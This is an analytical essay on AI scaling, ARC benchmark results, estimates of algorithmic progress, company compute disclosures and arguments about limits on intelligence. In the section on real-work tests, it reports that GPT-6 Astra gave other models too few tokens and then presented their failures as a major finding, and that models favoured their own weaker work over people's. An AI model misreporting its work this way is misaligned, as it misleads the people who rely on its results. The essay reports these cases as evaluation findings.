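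Sutton was right that Go programs turned out not to need human expertise. But the fast chips were useless for Go until somebody found a design that could exploit them, and the better design then needed fewer chips. The bitter lesson is best read as advice to look for designs that keep improving as compute grows. It doesn't imply that today's design will keep improving that way until it reaches AGI.

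Russell also found new evidence in Go. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by slowly encircling one of its ring-shaped groups of stones, a danger the program failed to detect. Researchers including Russell had trained another program to find such weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the tactic from it. Russell concluded that the losing program had never properly learned what a connected group of stones is, although it had played millions of games and could beat any professional in normal play.

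Sutton has since turned against language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write rather than to predict what will happen when they act, that they have no goal in the outside world, and that they stop learning once customers start using them. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another instance of the bitter lesson, because language models rely on the human knowledge in internet text. Reinforcement learning meets part of his objection by letting models learn through trial and error, but this learning usually stops when training stops. Sutton, the best-known advocate of general methods and compute, thus agrees with the critics about language models but rejects the idea that researchers should build in more human insight.

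### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced a test of the ability he thought was missing. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by making every enclosed area yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Every puzzle has its own rule and the final test puzzles are secret, so memorising old answers should not help much.

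For years the results favoured Chollet. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, after a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. Then scores rose so fast that the organisers, now a foundation called ARC Prize, twice introduced a harder version. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

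| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5% | cents per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | 75.7% | about $20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | about $4,500 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | competition winner | 24.03% | about $0.20 per puzzle |
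| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | competition winner | 91.25% | similar hardware limit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |

Both o3 results come from the same model. The high-compute run used 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher. A year later, OpenAI got a slightly better score while spending nearly 400 times less. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but cheaper chips can account for at most a small part of so large a drop.

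The ARC-AGI-2 competition gives a cleaner comparison, because the organisers limit the hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. Together those chips have about half the rated speed of a single H100. Entrants in 2025 had essentially the same hardware and scored no higher than 24%, so extra compute at test time explains almost none of the gain.

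Frieder's system, however, relied on training compute that somebody else had paid for. Frieder started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, then removed its less useful parts and stored much of the rest at three bits per number so that it would fit on the chips. The 2025 teams had no such model available. Frieder credits the result to many small choices in design, training and inference rather than any single one, and does not estimate how much of it came from the base model.

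On ARC-AGI-3, the largest measured effect came from how testers connected the model to the games. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it retain its earlier reasoning and by condensing long histories instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same change raised the newer model's score at "high" reasoning effort from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from $40,705 to $18,817. Much of Astra's trouble came from testing software that discarded its earlier reasoning, though a critic who saw only the lower score might have concluded that its design lacked some faculty.

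Within the standard set-up, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because it needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

So the compute used to answer questions accounts for little of the rise since 2024. The share due to training compute is unknown, and Astra does not help settle it. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is the company's program of giant data centers, and a looped model runs its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. If that description is right, OpenAI changed both the scale and the design at once.

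At the other extreme, Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small Transformer built only for ARC puzzles. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a far higher share than GPT-4o solved on a comparable set, with a tiny fraction of the training compute. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and it can't do any other kind of task.

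Both camps can claim these results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, felt vindicated that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, though he doubts that success on ARC proves general intelligence (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But the behaviour also seems to count against the second premise. Astra is still a neural network trained on a large scale, and it invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves, which is at least a small example of what Russell said programs could not do.

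By Chollet's definition, a high score means less once developers have trained their systems for the test. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on public ARC puzzles, among other data, and recent competitors have generated large numbers of artificial ones. Some of the rise in scores therefore comes from training on similar puzzles. That explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3, whose secret games have unfamiliar rules, although developers can train on similar games too.

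### What strong models still do badly

Puzzles with one right answer are a poor guide to how well models do ordinary work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

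The models did well at coding and data analysis but badly where the task called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a major finding about those models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to copy, it included far too much information.

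Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's set-up, so the games in that benchmark do not measure whatever the model lacks.

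These weaknesses are real, but the critics' argument holds only if they persist as systems of the same kind grow, and that is doubtful. The best score by a Claude model on the test rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, even though they had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments. A shortage of good ideas probably held them back more than a shortage of chips. But one target method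 is a small sample, and models trained with more compute might have had better ideas, so the shortage of ideas could itself come from a shortage of compute in training.

### If the right design needs very little compute

The view that current AI has the wrong design can be a reason to think that advanced AI needs far less hardware than anyone is now buying, although people usually take it as a reason to expect advanced AI later. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that scaling laws describe particular architectures and training methods. They cannot show how much compute a different design would need.

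Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning methods. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% probability that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate allows people about three years to make the AI's algorithm efficient after it becomes widely known. He is quite confident that reaching this level takes important new ideas.

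His starting point is Carlsmith's count of signals between nerve cells. Byrnes thinks the lower estimates of the number of synapses and their firing rate are more plausible, and that one operation per signal is enough:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second

The RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second. Byrnes considers even this range too high an estimate of the computing power needed, because copying the brain signal by signal is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. An engineer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for the chip. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the computation by another factor of 100, but admits he gives no justification for the number.

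Training might also take little compute. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra.

The strongest technical objection concerns memory. A graphics card does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch data, while the brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 graphics card could read 100 times a second. He later doubted this limit, partly because a man named Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and raised it to 100 gigabytes. That is about four times what the card's memory holds, and the card could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his headline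 estimate, since a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks training an AGI would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it needs. Byrnes takes Cannell's objection to be that storing the brain's knowledge in less memory would mean doing more computation to use it. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly yet seems to need about a tenth as much arithmetic per "thought" as the comparable part of the brain. This estimate depends on treating one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thinking, which is a very loose comparison.

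If synapses have to be counted one by one, Byrnes estimates that an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, or roughly 400 to 4,000 cards at 24 gigabytes each. His headline claim would be badly wrong, but this would still be far less hardware than the million-plus H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even the median forecast he cites from the forecasting site Metaculus, 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, would take only about 150 H100s at their rated speed.

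A more serious doubt is whether anybody will find such an algorithm. The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but it may contain many evolved details that researchers cannot easily rediscover. Byrnes thinks a small team could identify the important ones by trial and error, a judgement about neuroscience that few people can check. On his own list of ways he could be wrong, the most likely is that researchers miss an important principle of how the brain works and make up for it with brute force. The first AGI would then need a great deal of compute, even though a design that needed much less was possible.

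## How much recent progress came from better methods

AI that could run on Byrnes's gaming card would need a design that nobody has found. Meanwhile, developers have kept reducing the compute that familiar designs need by using better training methods and data. If these savings now contribute more to AI progress each year than new chips do, a chip shortage would slow AI less than the spending on data centers suggests.

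### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually fix a level of capability and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. If one company reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 2.5 × 10^24, methods have become four times as efficient. The usual name for this is *algorithmic progress*, although it also includes better data. Some researchers give a halving time instead of a yearly gain. If the compute needed halves every h months, methods become 2^(12/h) times as efficient each year.

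The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models". They gathered more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the loss formula in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The uncertainty range was five to 14 months, equivalent to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They found that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods had.

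Loss on a fixed text leaves out whatever developers achieve after pretraining. In December 2025 Ho and another group of colleagues therefore used test scores instead, in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. The group solved this by placing models and tests on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

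A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and the parameter *a* sets how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty. Two models that were never given the same test can then be compared through a third that was given both tests. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has used it to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

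Later that month Aaron Scher, a researcher on AI governance, estimated far higher gains for 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined test index, he kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those. The median line showed a 16-fold gain a year, and his own weighted average was 60-fold, meaning that the compute needed halves every two months. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

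Scher's lines track models that are catching up to a level another developer has already reached. A follower can train its model on the leader's output, copy published methods and prepare for well-known tests. The leader has no stronger model to copy, so a 60-fold gain for followers doesn't mean that the best models improve that fast. However, the catch-up rate is more relevant to how soon a dangerous ability becomes cheap.

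Combining these rates with the average growth in training compute, 4.3-fold a year, gives a rough division of credit. Because the two gains multiply, the shares are calculated from logarithms:

share from methods = ln(gain from methods) / (ln(gain from methods) + ln(4.3))

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | about 3 | 43% |
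| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined test scores | up to 2025 | about 6 | 55% |
| Scher, median | combined test scores, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16 | 66% |
| Scher, weighted average | combined test scores, catching up | 2023–2025 | 60 | 74% |

The two estimates by Ho's groups attribute about half of the leading models' progress to better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher share, perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and attributes the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

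### Better data and copying

Estimates can agree even when they describe different things, so their agreement does not necessarily amount to independent confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three well-known estimates. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a gain of about fourfold a year, equivalent to a halving time of about six months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models to derive a threefold yearly gain, equivalent to about 7½ months.

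Byrnes objects that the figures measure different things. Epoch AI's figure concerns the compute needed to *train* a model to a given loss, over a decade in which the field switched to a new design. The price study concerns the cost of *running* a model that gets a given score, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Distillation can cut that cost without any new algorithm, but only if a large model already exists to learn from. Better data also counts as algorithmic progress in most of these figures, though a company may have paid thousands of experts to produce it.

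*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, points to published methods that save compute. Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters, reduces the compute needed by about a factor of two by itself. A comparison of model families starting with DeepMind's Gopher of 2021 shows a more than tenfold gain in compute efficiency on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, without distillation or artificial training data. That answers the point about copying, but much of the tenfold gain may still have come from choosing better web pages.

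For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other.

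The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, builders of public collections were searching the whole web and using trained filters to pick out the pages that improve a model most, a change that didn't require a new kind of network.

Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for the largest models. A small model can store little, so it gains a lot when its developers remove poor text from the training data, whereas a large one can absorb nearly everything. Much research on model design also aims to make very large training runs possible rather than to save compute. These runs tend to break down because the parameter updates grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and better designs let developers use amounts of compute that would otherwise have been useless.

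Together, the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below most other estimates, and the most likely reason is that the experiment was small. GPT-6 Astra took nearly a hundred million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest models.

### Methods that work better at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall when they tried to trace the sources of past gains. Their 2025 paper, "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI", starts from an estimated total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main inventions of the period from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others that they found in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving at least a 220-fold gain unexplained.

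They explained most of the gap by training models at several sizes. Before the Transformer, developers commonly built language models as LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The Transformer was only moderately better in small runs, but its advantage grew with compute. Extending that trend to large runs brought the total they could explain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many other past improvements in pretraining were also *scale-dependent*, meaning that they saved proportionally more compute in larger runs.

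Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" is a network that uses only a small part of itself for each token. Suppose it is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain rises by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, then

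gain = 1.1 × (compute / 10^20)^0.112

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

A university group that can use only 10^20 FLOP would save about 9% of its compute and might drop the idea, while a company training at 10^25 FLOP would save three quarters.

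If the company adopts the method when its runs take 10^22 FLOP, and later builds enough data centers to train at 10^25, its effective compute rises from 10^22 to 4 × 10^25, or 4,000-fold. The added chips alone would have given a 1,000-fold increase and the method alone 1.8-fold, which multiply to 1,800-fold. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from having both. Whether to count it as algorithmic progress or compute growth is a matter of convention, so no division of credit like the one in the earlier table can be exact.

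The distortion grows with the time between measurements. Davidson imagines a company that trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company will report a 3.3-fold gain. But suppose it used the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it. The gain would then be 2.5-fold, which is what the new methods were worth without additional chips. He guesses that companies remeasure every few months, in which case the two figures would be close. The distortion is much larger for a comparison spanning a decade in which training runs grew by many factors of ten.

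### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a speedup of between 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

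GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.47 equally likely next tokens. A year of progress at the old rate would lower that number to 2.42, and a year at the new rate would lower it to 2.11. Scaling laws instead predict that the fall in loss should slow down if compute grows steadily, because each further cut takes more compute than the one before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. Capability rose a great deal in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scores 149 on the index where GPT-4o scores 127, largely because of reinforcement learning, although the two models have about the same loss. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023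 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

Recent progress is hard to attribute to just methods or just compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began improving faster at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, and that companies also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute within the same few months. Training a model to reason is a new method, but it works by making good use of more compute. One measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on that setting.

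In 2026 the pattern reversed. The loss began to fall quickly, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers offer a tentative explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, they suggest, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves. OpenAI may have gained mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from better prediction since. Whatever the explanation, **a sevenfold faster fall in loss is not sevenfold faster progress in capability.**

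### What could explain the break in 2026

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The small sample alone is unlikely to have produced the break in the curve. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so quirks of the sample affect all the models and largely cancel when they are compared.

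A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the new tokens cover more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the switch added 0.045 to the loss of every later model, the real fall in the three or so years before the break would be about 0.12 instead of 0.07. There would still be a break, but it would be a little over fourfold instead of sevenfold.

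The mix of training data could matter more. Training newer models on more code will lower their loss on a sample of code, without necessarily improving their predictions of anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, names the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was limited to code.

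In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the break can be explained without a new cause. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. gw's explanation is that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

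A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI could have produced most of the break by catching up on such a backlog, even if its research had not sped up at all. At METR's rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026, or 13% of GPT-4o's loss. With the exponent that Kaplan's group found in 2020, a 13% fall takes about 16 times as much effective compute. Two years of growth in training compute at the average rate would multiply effective compute by 18, and two years of better methods at threefold a year would multiply it by another nine. The exponent was fitted to web text and much older models, so the requirement could easily be several times higher or lower.

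The remaining explanation, that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself, is unlikely to account for the initial break because of the timing. gw puts the largest training runs at three to four months, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that an improvement in pretraining takes three to six months to show up in a model. Spud must therefore have depended mainly on methods its developers had chosen by the end of 2025. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the overall speed-up from AI tools at 15 to 20%, which is also far too small to make the loss fall seven times faster.

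AI assistance may matter more for the models that followed. METR credits AI with 80% of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic, though Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it has happened yet.

The timing of the two companies' speed-ups is also evidence against a shared cause. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once, when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the later speed-up, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it had them too. The author suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement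 learning later than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, fits this picture fairly well. METR thinks the loss may have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic would have had less to catch up on. The companies measured loss on different texts, however, so the sizes of the two speedups can't be compared directly.

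A backlog of methods and a delayed increase in scale are therefore the most likely main causes, with some contribution from the choice of test data. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the training compute for each of the 13 models, which would allow the chart of loss against compute that Raschka asked for. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs explain the break, but if they lie well below it, better methods or data do.

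### Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic has released more information about compute than OpenAI, but still not much. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that most of the 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, his co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The FLOP total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out.

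Early in 2025, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either. It cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and the company expected future models to be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. If Sonnet took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Anthropic's models would have reached nearly 4 × 10^26 by late 2026 at the industry's average growth rate. Most of them stayed below a quarter of that while becoming far more capable, which supports Kaplan's claim.

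The disclosure also affects published estimates of algorithmic progress, which depend on outsiders' guesses about compute. Suppose a researcher calculates that methods became six times as efficient in a year. If she then learns that the newer model took only a third of the compute she had assumed, the corrected gain is 18-fold. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of the newest models more than that of older ones, they have underestimated how much methods improved.

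Three points weaken the case that recent progress came from better methods. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, which may leave out the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also guesses that new methods in 2026 increased effective compute about threefold. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

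Anthropic may also have used more expensive models to help build some of the cheaper ones. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may owe part of its ability to distillation from Mythos 5. If so, the training compute for Opus 4.8 understates the total needed to produce it, because it leaves out the compute used to train Mythos 5.

Finally, the figure excludes the experiments Anthropic ran to find its better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports this. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If each chip runs at 40% of that speed and costs $3 per hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, enough for nearly 30 such runs. It released only a handful of models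 in that time, so most of the $6 billion probably went to experiments and other research.

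## Limits set by data, experiments and unpredictability

Some critics would grant AI developers a perfect design and unlimited chips, and would still expect many problems to stay unsolved for years. They reason as follows:

1. Many important problems, such as how to slow ageing, depend on facts that nobody knows yet.
2. People obtain such facts by observation and experiment, which can go no faster than the cells, machines or societies they study.
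3. Harder thinking about the known facts cannot replace the missing ones.
4. Beyond some point, a more intelligent system will therefore solve these problems no sooner.

This argument challenges the ceiling claim, which holds that compute sets the upper limit on what an intelligence could achieve in the world. Few people deny that some facts are missing or that experiments take time. The disagreement is over how much a better thinker could work out from known facts, and how much it could speed up the search for new ones.

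### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his 2008 blog essay *Thinkism*, he argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the biology ever published. Finding out requires experiments, many of which take months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. He added that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

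Kelly thought that not much would happen the day after an AI first surpassed people. This was a reply to a story some enthusiasts told, in which the AI works out within hours how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the products, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

One step of the story, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has since become possible, at least for natural proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and within two years DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million. Measuring a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. However, these predictions have not led to the self-building machine in the story, and AlphaFold could replace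 so many experiments only because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured during the previous half-century.

Kelly (2017) later accepted that AI would speed up discovery significantly and denied only that the results would be instant. His conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds. He would still be right about thinkism even if AI changed the world very quickly, for example by cutting the time needed to cure a disease from fifty years to five.

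### Culture and environment

Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet sees a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and he thinks people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do. He believes most human intelligence lies in civilisation, outside our heads. A person with Einstein's brain born in the Stone Age would not have discovered relativity. Chollet also pointed to children who grew up without human company and could never learn to speak.

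Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that the children show little about minds in general. Human babies almost always grow up among people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them, but an engineer might be able to design a mind that could. He gave AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. Human Go masters depend on teachers and on centuries of recorded games, but the program surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself.

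But AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, which perfectly simulate the only world it had to deal with. It could play nearly five million games in those three days, and each was an experiment that cost almost nothing. Clinical trials can't be run at anything like that speed or scale. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can do without human culture where experiments are cheap and exact, but it doesn't answer Kelly's point about cells and colliders.

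Language models weaken Chollet's argument in a different way. They train on a large share of what people have written, so they begin with much of the culture that he thought an isolated machine would lack. They still lack whatever people haven't written down or haven't yet discovered.

### Learning from real use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this missing part is large. In *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations.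 Their main argument concerns the last two stages and is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Both improve by trying something, collecting data on the result and adjusting. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because crashes can kill people, so each round of road testing could be only a little more ambitious than the last. Many organisations also depend on unrecorded knowledge, so an AI system may have to learn each workplace separately.

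Existing data can mislead. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. Using more computing power on the same records would probably have led to the same error. But a sharper analyst might have noticed the mistake without a trial, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to get better at catching such errors.

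They also argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy will often require experiments on people, and that societies should not let AI developers scale these up quickly. This limit comes from law and ethics, so a government could relax it, whereas changing the rules would not shorten the time a tumour takes to grow.

### Getting more from the same data

Two observers can learn very different amounts from the same facts. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet illustrates this with coin flips. A simple statistical rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance that the next flip will be heads after M heads and N tails:

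chance of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

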